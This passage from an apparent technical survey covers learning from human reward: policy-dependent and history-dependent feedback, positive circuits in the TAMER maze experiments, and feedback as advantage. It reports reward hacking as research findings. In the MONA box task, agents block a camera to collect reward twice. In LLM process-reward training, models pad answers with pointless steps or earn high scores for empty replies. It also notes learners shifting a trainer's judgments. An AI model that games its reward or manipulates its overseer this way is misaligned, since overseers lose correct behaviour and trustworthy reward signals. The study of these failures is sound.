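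A more modest aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) studies this problem with rewards that can change at every step and that the learner sees only after acting. Jin (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, notes that existing algorithms keep the total shortfall on the order of √T after T rounds, even if an adversary picks the rewards. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 100, or 0.01 per round. The transitions must stay fixed, because no algorithm can guarantee a vanishing shortfall per round when an adversary controls those too. This condition is easy to meet when a person gives rewards by remote control, since that changes the rewards but not how actions affect the environment.

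A harder condition to meet is that the rewards must not depend on what the learner does. According to *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), most of these algorithms assume an "oblivious" source, which sets all its rewards in advance. The best fixed policy is then scored on the same sequence of rewards that the learner faced. This is reasonable when the rewards depend on the weather, but much less so when they come from a trainer who is watching, since MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge the same step differently depending on how the learner has been behaving.

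### Feedback that responds to the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models an environment that changes with the learner's policy. Under policy π, the rewards become r_π and the transitions become P_π. The paper's examples include recommender systems that change how people use a platform and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians behave.

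When rewards and transitions depend on the policy, there are two kinds of solution. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best response to the rewards and transitions it produces, so a learner that treats these as fixed would not improve on it by changing policy. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the highest return when each policy is evaluated under the rewards and transitions it would produce. If the reward function and transitions are fixed, the two definitions are equivalent.

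A small example shows how they come apart. The owner wants the dog to sit at the door (action A) every time. Lying down (action B) is acceptable but not as good. The owner also praises a behaviour less once it has become a habit. If p is the share of the time that the dog sits, the two actions earn

A: 1 − p, and B: 0.8 − (1 − p).

Praise for each action fades with that action's own share, from a starting level of 1 for sitting and 0.8 for lying down.

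| Share of A (p) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.405 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose the dog's program repeatedly fits a fixed reward to recent presses and switches to the best policy for that fit. It occasionally tries the other action so that it has an estimate for both. A dog that always lies down finds that sitting earns 1, so it switches to sitting. Praise for sitting then drops to 0 while lying down would earn 0.8, so it switches back, and it keeps alternating forever. Each new fit predicts a reward of 1 or 0.8 per step, but the dog collects 0 or −0.2, respectively.

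The two actions earn the same when 1 − p = p − 0.2, which gives p = 0.6. This is the stable mix, because neither action looks better than the other. The average reward collected is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(p − 0.2) = −2p² + 2.2p − 0.2,

which peaks at p = 0.55. The owner, meanwhile, wants p = 1. So a dog that gets better at collecting praise, moving from the stable mix to the optimal one, sits slightly less often than before. Mandal and colleagues give a similar example with one state and two actions, in which a stable policy always plays one action and earns ½ per step, while playing the other action a quarter of the time earns slightly more.

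One way to stop the alternation is to make the learner move less far. Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², where d records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The penalty favours spreading choices out. Written in terms of shares, the refitting rule in the example becomes

new p = 0.5 + (0.6 − p)/λ.

With λ = 2, a dog that starts at p = 0 moves to 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, then 0.55, and eventually settles at about 0.533. In this example the dog settles for any λ above 1, but a larger λ makes it settle closer to an even split.

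Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges in general if λ is large enough relative to how sharply the environment reacts. But with one state, fixed transitions and γ = 0.99, their sufficient condition requires λ to exceed 2.4 billion times the sensitivity of the reward. A penalty that large would overwhelm the feedback, so the theorem is little help in predicting whether a practical system would converge.

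*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the requirement that rewards react smoothly. The learner draws its policy at random from all those it has tried, and the method only needs this mixture to be stable on average. In each state, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ηQ), so better actions gradually become more likely. In the fading-praise example, small steps bring p to 0.6. If the transitions are fixed, the distance from stability goes to zero however abruptly the rewards react.

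The guarantee is slow for a person giving feedback in real time. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, bringing the guaranteed error within one unit of return takes about 3,500 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 35 million at γ = 0.99, with a new policy in every round. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the trainer alters the transitions, for example by closing a gate once the dog has misbehaved. The error then has a floor that can be as high as γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where ε_P measures how far the transition probabilities can move. With ε_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the floor is 9 out of a maximum return of 10. Mandal proves that some floor is unavoidable when the learner has a limited number of trials, though the proven minimum is much lower.

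The work above aims to find a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that stable policies are generally suboptimal and calls for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Mandal describes recent methods that do so under extra regularity conditions. This is progress for a system whose income really is its goal. In the fading-praise example, switching to the optimal policy would take the dog from 0.6 to 0.55.

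### Feedback that depends on earlier history

Performative models assume that the trainer reacts to the current policy, but some trainers also react to the learner's past actions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) allow the loss on each round to depend on the player's entire sequence of actions. They show that the usual measure of success is then much less meaningful.

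Their argument also applies to the dog. An owner might form a lasting opinion on the first walk. If the dog's first move is into the garden, the owner presses −1 every time after that, whatever the dog does. Otherwise, every later press is +1. Ordinary regret compares the reward the dog received with what another action would have earned after the same past. On each later walk all actions earn the same reward, so a dog that gets −1 every time has no regret from those walks. Yet it would be getting 2 more per press if it had stayed on the path from the start. Arora and colleagues define policy regret to capture this difference. It scores each alternative as if the learner had followed it from the beginning and received the reactions it would have caused.

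No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible responder. A learner has to act on the first round, and for any action it is likely to choose, some possible responder would punish it for that action in every later round. Its average loss per round would then never shrink.

The situation improves if the trainer remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary algorithm into one that copes with this:

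1. The algorithm picks an action and repeats it for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. During the batch, it learns nothing.
3. At the end, it receives the average loss for the batch and treats it as the result of a single round.

If the owner judges each walk against the previous three and each batch lasts thirty walks, the dog's earlier behavior affects at most a tenth of the feedback in a batch. The rest depends only on the new habit. With batching, an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

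Ordinary regret and policy regret are closely linked to the performative solutions. At the stable mix of 0.6, neither action would have earned more after the same past, so the dog has no reason to change if it is judged by ordinary regret. Policy regret compares the stable mix with 0.55, the mix that earns most once the owner has adapted. Policy regret better measures how much feedback a learner could have collected, so minimizing it leads to the same conflict with what the owner wants.

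Having several states makes the problem much harder. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) consider a learner facing an opponent who responds to its policies. Even if the opponent has a short memory and always responds by the same rule, the learner may have to try nearly every policy, because the responses to different policies can be unrelated. If the dog can choose differently at each step, a five-step walk with three tiles and three actions allows 3¹⁵ deterministic policies, or about 14 million. Nguyen-Tang and Arora restore regret of order √T by assuming the opponent is consistent, meaning it responds similarly to similar policies.

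*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate when the learner sees only part of the situation. The opponent's responses must vary smoothly with the policy, and its memory must be bounded or fade geometrically. The observations must also reveal enough about what is hidden. A patient owner may meet these conditions reasonably well. An owner who suddenly loses patience violates the smoothness condition, and one who never forgets the learner's first mistake violates the memory condition.

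### What a fixed approximation can lose

A designer may decide to use a fixed reward function anyway, as an approximation. Suppose that R(s,a) is within ε of the expected feedback after every possible history. Let J_F(π) be the feedback return that policy π would really collect, and J_R(π) the return that R predicts for it. The two differ by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second and so on, so for any policy

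|J_F(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Now let π_R be the best policy for R and π_F the best policy for the real feedback. Then

J_F(π_R) ≥ J_R(π_R) − ε/(1 − γ)
≥ J_R(π_F) − ε/(1 − γ)
≥ J_F(π_F) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

The first and last lines use the bound above, and the middle line holds because π_R is the best policy for R. A learner that optimises the approximation therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of feedback return. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.2/0.01 = 20. If presses run from −1 to +1, the highest possible return is 100, so an error of 0.1 per step can reduce the return by a fifth of the maximum. The bound is tight. If R gives two actions almost equal rewards, but the higher reward is ε too high and the other is ε too low, the learner loses nearly 2ε on every step.

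The derivation works for any kind of departure, including dependence on the policy, but ε must bound the error everywhere. Data from the current policy can't show that it does. In the fading-praise example, the reward fitted at p = 0 is exactly right for that policy but wrong by 1 once the dog switches to sitting.

Even a very small ε doesn't guarantee that the learner meets the task objective. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) starts from a similar standard bound, that an error of ε in the reward changes the best action values by at most ε/(1 − γ). The best policy can still change abruptly, because when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in reward can switch the learner completely from one to the other. Suppose the owner's presses average 0.50 when the dog waits inside the gate and 0.48 when it waits in the road just outside, because the two look much alike from the house. An error slightly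 above 0.01 in each estimate can reverse the order. The dog then gives up 0.02 per step, or 2 units of return at γ = 0.99, and spends its time in the road. Xu shows that adding a bonus for randomness makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, but the dog would still spend about half its time in the road.

A learner can also forgo a lot of feedback without harm. The fixed reward function that best approximates the fading praise gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, with an error of up to 0.5. A learner that optimises it always sits, which is what the owner wants. It collects 0 praise per step when it could collect 0.405, which lowers its return by 40.5. The bound measures how much praise the learner forgoes, and how much that matters depends on whether the trainer wanted the learner to accumulate praise.

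### Making the history part of the state

A fixed reward function always exists if the state includes the whole history. The expected feedback is then by definition a function of the current state and action, so none of the departures above remain. Bowling and colleagues treat their history-dependent reward the same way.

The reply is correct and sometimes practical. For the owner who wants the dog indoors unless its first tile was muddy, the state only needs to include whether that tile was muddy. This turns four tiles into eight states, and an ordinary reward function is then enough. Reward machines do this systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward depend only on the present again. In its mining example, the machine's memory records whether the learner has collected gold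 or platinum, and the reward for reaching the market is 1 or 1.1 accordingly. Classical reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, and the paper extends them so that they can. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* proves that a learner which sees both the original state and the memory loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history.

In these cases a designer knows what to remember. With a human trainer, the relevant memory includes the person's expectations, patience and mood, which the learner can't observe and has to infer from button presses. A single button may well not meet Arora's condition that observations be revealing enough, because a bored trainer and a satisfied one both press nothing.

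Using the full history as the state avoids hidden variables from the interaction itself, but no history occurs twice within a training run, because it grows with every step. The learner therefore can't average several presses for the same state, and a replay buffer holds no experience of any state it will visit again. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. With three actions, about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps are possible. The learner needs some assumption about which histories resemble each other, and the enlarged state was meant to make that kind of assumption unnecessary.

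The enlarged state also gives the learner a reason to change the trainer. Once the owner's expectations are part of the state, the dog's actions can change them just as they change which tile the dog is on. In the fading-praise example, a learner that models this finds that each sit makes sitting worth slightly less. It therefore sits less often, which is why the best share for collecting praise is 0.55 and not 0.6.

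Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this structure in general. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The learner's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. Putting θ into the state makes the overall reward rule formally fixed, but they point out that it doesn't settle which behaviour is best. Someone still has to decide whether to judge a step by the person's standards before it, at the time, or afterwards, and there may be no policy that is best by all three. Adding up live presses means judging each step by the person's standards at the time, which the learner can change.

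### Tasks that no fixed reward can express

A trainer sometimes needs rewards that depend on history. Abel and colleagues study which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest state, action and next state. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses it if the acceptable policies all have the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. They prove that no Markov reward function can express some tasks in some environments, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the position.

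A version with the dog can be checked by hand. On tiles 1 and 2 it can keep to the left or right edge of the path, which makes no difference to where it goes next. The owner accepts either edge but doesn't want the dog to weave from one to the other. Writing LR for left on tile 1 and right on tile 2, and leaving out the rest of the walk, the values are

V(LL) = R(1,L) + γR(2,L), V(RR) = R(1,R) + γR(2,R),
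V(LR) = R(1,L) + γR(2,R), V(RL) = R(1,R) + γR(2,L).

V(LL) + V(RR) therefore equals V(LR) + V(RL) for any rewards and discount factor, so the two acceptable policies can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones.

It is less clear how common such tasks are. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets may not resemble what people actually want. Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally as applying to any finite environment, which is too strong because in an environment with one state, a designer can give every acceptable action the same high reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) establishes exactly when a Markov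 reward can express tasks with several objectives, an aversion to risk, or conditions about what could happen.

For small environments, Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient test. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by one action, and uses linear programming to look for rewards that separate them. If no such rewards exist, the designer knows to add something to the state. For the dog, adding the edge it used on the previous tile is enough, because a penalty for switching edges then expresses the task.

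An owner with a remote control can teach this task without any such analysis, by pressing +1 when the dog stays on the same edge and −1 when it switches. The presses are consistent, but they depend on the previous step. Suppose the dog starts out choosing edges at random and its program fits a reward to the tile and action alone. On tile 2, half of its steps along the left edge follow a step on the left and earn +1, and the other half follow a step on the right and earn −1. The same is true of the right edge, with the sides reversed. The fitted reward is therefore 0 for both edges, so the dog keeps weaving.

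## Adding up human reward over time

A trainer can follow a fixed rule for pressing reward buttons and still not want the learner to collect as many positive presses as it can. A trainer who presses +1 usually means only that the last step was good, and may never have thought about the total.

### How praise creates positive circuits

Suppose the robot dog is on a longer path, with a tree five steps from the door. From the tree onwards, the owner presses +1 for each step towards the door and −1 for each step back. The dog can also circle the tree. The owner would rather it headed for the door but doesn't like to discourage it, so she presses +1 on about half of the circling steps. Circling gives an average reward of 0.5 per step and can go on forever. Walking from the tree to the door gives a total reward of 5, and then the episode ends.

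With γ = 0.99, the two are worth

circling: 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50,
walking: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9.

A dog that maximises its return will therefore never leave the tree, even though the owner praised the right route twice as generously. With a shorter horizon, the right route has the higher return.

| γ | Circling forever | Five steps to the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
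| 0.9 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4.9 |
| 1 | no limit | 5 |

Walking is worth (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) and circling is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so circling is worth more once γ⁵ exceeds 0.5, at about γ = 0.87. The owner could try to compensate by giving extra presses when the dog arrives. At γ = 0.99 the last step would have to earn about 48 presses instead of one, and at γ = 1 no number of presses would be enough.

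Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that brings the learner back to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Most tasks in which the learner can retrace its steps or stand still contain many loops, and a single loop with a net gain is enough to cause the problem.

People make this likely because they praise more than they punish. Most of Sophie's trainers did so even while she was doing badly. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or mountain car, and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had learners that couldn't clear ten lines a game, so good play can't explain all the praise.

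*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) also found that people gave more positive than negative feedback on average. In the experiment, 14 people rated recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Although half of the recordings each person saw were clear failures, the ratio of positive to negative presses averaged 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces may be chance (p = 0.061). The robot wasn't learning from the presses, so a wish to help it learn can't be the only reason people are generous.

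### Varying the discount factor

Most of the early systems used low discount factors. Cobot's was 0.7, Sophie's was 0.75, and TAMER's was effectively 0. The prosthetic arm used γ = 0.99, but its steps were so short that a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its weight. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone point out this pattern and test whether positive circuits can explain it.

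They began with mountain car. They fitted 19 reward models to the presses of 19 earlier trainers, and used each model as the reward function for a version of Sarsa(λ) that could look up to three steps ahead. Each car made 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 cars ended up using all 400 steps without reaching the top, the worst possible performance. So did 18 of the 19 cars with γ = 0.99. Many had driven well at first but got worse with further learning. For all 19 reward models, the car with γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than the car with γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the cars trained at γ = 1, and each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

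The human reward in these models came from people training a learner that responds only to immediate reward. They might have rewarded a learner that looks ahead differently, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained the far-sighted learner live. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, and asked them to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps of about 0.8 seconds each. Trainers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Videos and a practice session taught them which key rewarded and which punished, that rapid presses sent a stronger signal, and that a slight delay was fine. The researchers didn't tell them the numerical values and let them decide what to reward.

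The frog's algorithm, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard planning method. While TAMER fits Ĥ(s,a) to the presses, the planner sweeps through all 30 cells about 40 times per step, updating each cell's value by Bellman's equation with Ĥ(s,a) in place of R(s,a). The frog then takes the action with the highest value. This requires a complete map of the maze, which the researchers supplied. Planning with the map keeps the frog within a few steps of the best possible behaviour for the current reward model, so if it fails at the task, the cause is probably the objective rather than a poor search for the maximum.

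Knox and Stone compared discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Removing incomplete and non-compliant sessions left 42 trainers. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The number of frogs that reached the water all five times differed clearly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), less clearly between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), and not significantly between 0 and 0.7.

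The trainers' key presses fit this explanation well. At every discount factor, all the frogs that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any frog that reached it. This would be very odd if there were no positive circuits. Two thirds of the trainers gave mostly positive reward, but most of those working with γ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. Some trainers seem to have adapted their reward, and one in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

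Adapting usually wasn't enough to prevent positive circuits, which are loops with a net gain in reward. Of the 42 finished reward models, 35 had at least one. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created one. The seven models without a positive circuit all came from people who gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment. A positive circuit doesn't harm a learner with γ = 0, and many of the 35 models came from successful short-horizon sessions. But with any of those 35 models, a learner with γ = 1 would never reach the water.

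### Making the goal a way back to the start

In the episodic task, the learner loses all further praise when it reaches the goal. In a continuing task, someone carries the dog back to the tree each time it reaches the door, so the walk becomes a loop too. The dog gets +1 a step on this loop, so at γ = 0.99 its discounted total is 100, compared with 50 for circling.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 trainers after filtering. Reaching the water now took the frog back to its starting cell. The harm largely disappeared for γ below 1. Success was similar at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, though slightly higher at 0.99 than at the others. It was lower at γ = 1, where returns can be infinite in a task that never ends. Frogs that had received relatively more praise no longer did worse, and in the groups with γ of 0.9 or less they did better, as one would expect if trainers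 praise good performance.

The conversion doesn't remove positive circuits, so it helps only if the right route earns more reward per step than every other loop. Suppose the owner gets used to the dog's walk and presses on only two of the five steps. Walking is then worth about 40, and the dog goes back to circling the tree. This is a realistic worry because Cobot's most persistent users pressed less once it behaved as they liked, though the maze sessions were probably too short to reveal such a decline.

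Even when a learner with γ = 0 does about as well, a far-sighted learner has the advantage that it can learn the task's goal as well as which steps to take. With γ = 0, the trainer has to make the right action look best in every state. With a higher γ, in a continuing task, a reward of +1 at the water and 0 everywhere else would be enough to define the goal, and the planner could work out the route.

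Knox and Stone tested this on frogs that had already reached the water five times. First they started each frog from each of ten cells off the shortest route. Of the 19 frogs trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten cells, and success was generally lower at lower discount factors. Then they blocked the usual route near the end and gave each frog 100 steps to find another. Nine of the 19 frogs trained at γ = 0.99 found one, along with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. None trained below 0.9 succeeded.

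These results made VI-TAMER the first algorithm to learn successfully from live human reward while giving substantial weight to rewards far in the future. But ten of the 19 frogs failed the harder test. Many people praise individual steps, and a reward of +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one marks a route without identifying the goal. Frogs trained at different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the maze, which could explain some of the difference in the first test.

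### When the learner can't plan everywhere

A learner can update all 30 cells many times a second, but it can't do the same for every state of a large task. Most practical algorithms mainly update states near the current one. Knox and Stone therefore built a second version, aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating 40-step paths from the frog's current position. They still used a continuing task and a γ of 0.99, so the main change was which values the algorithm updated.

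Performance dropped sharply, with the median frog needing 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The researchers suspect that praise is again the cause. All value estimates start at 0. Once the trainer has praised a few steps, the cells nearby have positive values, while the cells the frog has never considered still have 0. The frog keeps returning to the cells with positive values, so it rarely gets near the water, where the trainer could praise it. With these local updates, the continuing task no longer gave a clear improvement over the episodic one.

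The continuing version still helped in mountain car, where the cars sometimes explored at random and the reward models came from complete runs to the top. At γ = 0.99, it saved an average of 153 steps per attempt. Even so, performance was best at γ = 0.7 and poor above 0.9.

One possible fix is to subtract a running average of the reward from each new reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ). If praise averages 0.5 a step and γ = 0.99, the learner has to learn an offset of about 50 separately for each state before it can reliably distinguish states whose values differ by one or two points. Subtracting the average removes this offset, and doing so improved Q-learning on a range of continuing problems. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) likewise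 finds that it removes the harm from a large common offset.

For the frog, ordinary praise would then count as roughly 0, and unexplored cells would stop looking worse than familiar ones. Knox and Stone similarly suggested starting the reward model at an estimate of the average reward. Neither study of centering used human trainers, so its effect on live praise is unknown. Centering also doesn't suit episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant from every step can change which policy is best.

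Knox and Stone's last experiment added a black pit closer to the start than the water was. They compared VI-TAMER and aVI-TAMER, each with the episodic and the continuing task, at γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best. In the episodic task, aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, did better than VI-TAMER. More of its frogs reached the water at least ten times (p = 0.04), probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. A learner that maximises the sum of rewards less well can therefore be more useful when that sum is the wrong objective.

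These experiments used small mazes, online workers who trained for a few minutes, and keys worth +1 and −1. Knox and Stone warn that a different interface, set of instructions or task might change the results qualitatively. For example, trainers might give much less casual praise with a slider that rests at zero than with a key.

### What the remedies take from the trainer

Knox and Stone recommend short horizons for present applications, because large tasks make local updates hard to avoid. With a short horizon, being able to repeat a loop of actions doesn't make it more valuable to the learner. But the trainer has to do all the planning ahead and judge each of the learner's steps. If the usual route closes, the trainer has to teach a new one.

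In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accept this drawback for a different reason, which is to stop advanced AI systems from learning long strategies that earn high reward in ways nobody intended. Their method maximises only the immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one test, a learner had to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box there. Learners with long horizons blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. A learner with a horizon of one step didn't do this.

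The researchers generated the approval in this test with a programmed value function, adding noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer. With more noise, the learner had to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it do so without the trick. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their learner would also miss good strategies the overseer can't foresee, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. The method also doesn't help when a single step can earn undeserved approval.

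Even with a short horizon, a TAMER learner will go in circles if the trainer gives the most praise to the steps that form the circle. Eggers and colleagues tried to fix this by randomly turning some praise into punishment when a trainer seemed too generous. This improved learning from overly positive feedback in a small simulated grid. But their method measured generosity by comparing the trainer's presses with a programmed reward, which isn't available when the trainer is the only source of information. Turning praise into punishment at random also means the trainer can no longer rely on a press of +1 counting as +1.

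Making the task continuing restricts the trainer less. The trainer can still praise freely, and the designer can make the change inside the learner's program without telling anyone. However, the trainer must stay attentive after the lesson seems finished, because the successful route has to keep bringing more reward per step than the alternatives. The trainer also can no longer signal that one success is enough.

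Making all reward negative is the simplest remedy for a task that can end only at its goal. If the dog receives −1 for every step, circling the tree forever gives a total reward of −100 at γ = 0.99 and walking to the door gives about −4.9, so it heads for the door. But if the walk can also end in the garden, one step away, the dog goes there instead, because that route totals only −1. The owner would have to press −1 at least five times for the garden to make the door the better choice. Knox and Stone reject the remedy because the designer would need to know in advance that every ending is good, when deciding which endings are good is the trainer's job.

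*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a similar dilemma in programs that learn by imitating experts. Rewards that are always positive can encourage a program to avoid finishing, while rewards that are always negative create a different bias. People also use praise and punishment in different ways, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that removing praise limits what human trainers can express. It also notes that systems using brain signals have mostly relied on error responses alone and have still learned, so doing without praise may be acceptable for some tasks.

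A designer can also supply the negative part of the reward. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) added a programmed reward to ratings that 50 people gave learners continuously by moving a mouse. In two of the three tasks, finding a treasure and catching an opponent in a maze, the program took away 1 for each step and gave 10 for success. After ten minutes of feedback, the success rate was up to 30% higher than without it. This is good evidence that summing live human reward can work. However, the step penalty offset the praise, and attempts in these mazes lasted at most 15 seconds, which limited how much reward a learner could collect by looping. The designers could set this up because they already knew what counted as success.

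### Replacing the sum

Language model training has an equivalent of positive circuits. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, and training can add up the scores. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on mathematics problems with such scores plus a reward for the right answer. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, pointless steps, some of them just a word or an emoji, and became less accurate than a model trained on right answers alone. Padding raised the total reward because useless steps earned positive scores and the model could always write another. Human generosity wasn't the cause, since the scores came from automatically generated labels.

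Gao and colleagues found two ways to stabilise training. The first subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at 0, so a typical good step gets zero reward and a poor one gets a negative reward. This is close to all-negative reward, but the model still learns which endings are good from a separate check of the answer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) also uses only penalties for its rule-based checks on individual steps, so that an AI agent can't gain by adding steps. The second method rewards the difference between neighbouring scores. Most of the scores cancel when these differences are added up, so extra steps can't raise the total without limit.

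*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of step scores with their minimum. The scores came from a model trained on people's labels of whether individual steps in a large set of solutions were correct. With summed scores, training collapsed within 25 training steps, as the model learned to write promising thoughts about a problem without solving it. When the value of a solution depended on its lowest-scoring step, extra good steps added nothing, and the model did about as well as one trained on checked answers. But by training step 270 it was getting high scores for empty or irrelevant replies, and the researchers had to include checked answers for a tenth of the problems to keep training stable.

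A live trainer would find a minimum hard to work with. If the owner's thumb slipped and sent −1 on the way to the door, that press would set the value of the whole walk, however much praise the owner gave on the other steps.

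## Feedback that depends on how the learner currently behaves

A trainer's standards can rise as the learner improves. An owner who praised the robot dog in its first week just for keeping out of the garden may scold it for doing the same a month later. If people generally do this, their feedback depends on the learner's policy, as the performative models above assume. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way.

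### The virtual-dog experiment

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each person that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

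After every step, the person moved a slider with labels that ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The dog did not learn from this feedback. It took three preprogrammed walks from the same starting tile. Its behavior on the first two walks was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. On the third walk, every dog took the alright detour, so all three groups judged the same first step.

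| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

A fixed reward function would have given the same expected feedback in every group. Instead, people tended to praise the detour if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), but the "alright" and "good" groups didn't differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that people judge an improvement more kindly, but not that they judge a deterioration more harshly than a lack of progress.

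The researchers had also told participants how good the dog was. Someone training a real learner has to work this out by watching, so the effect could be weaker or slower to appear. The groups had also seen different walks, so we can't tell whether participants were responding to the dog's current policy or its history. For example, a person who had punished the alright dog for two walks without any effect may have lost patience.

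Two simple accounts each explain part of the table. If people compared each step with perfect behaviour, the detour would earn negative feedback in every group, but it earned praise after bad walks. If they compared each step with the dog's usual behaviour, the detour would earn praise after bad walks and punishment after good ones, which matches the results. But it would earn zero from people whose dog had always taken the detour, and they gave the lowest mean of all. MacGlashan and colleagues built on the second account, which at least explains why the feedback changed sign.

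### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a trainer's feedback f is roughly the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy, Q(s,a) − V(s). They note that professional animal trainers deliberately follow a similar pattern, which they learn from behaviour analysis. These trainers learn to praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, and to give stronger feedback for larger improvements. They also learn to reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later.

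All of this follows from the formula. Suppose the robot dog greets visitors at the door. It can bark, stand quietly or sit, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 to its owner, and its choice has no effect on later visits. Any future reward is then the same for all three actions and cancels out, so the advantage of an action is its worth minus the average worth of what the dog currently does. If the dog sits with probability p and otherwise barks, that average is 10p, and

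A(sit) = 10 − 10p, A(stand) = 5 − 10p.

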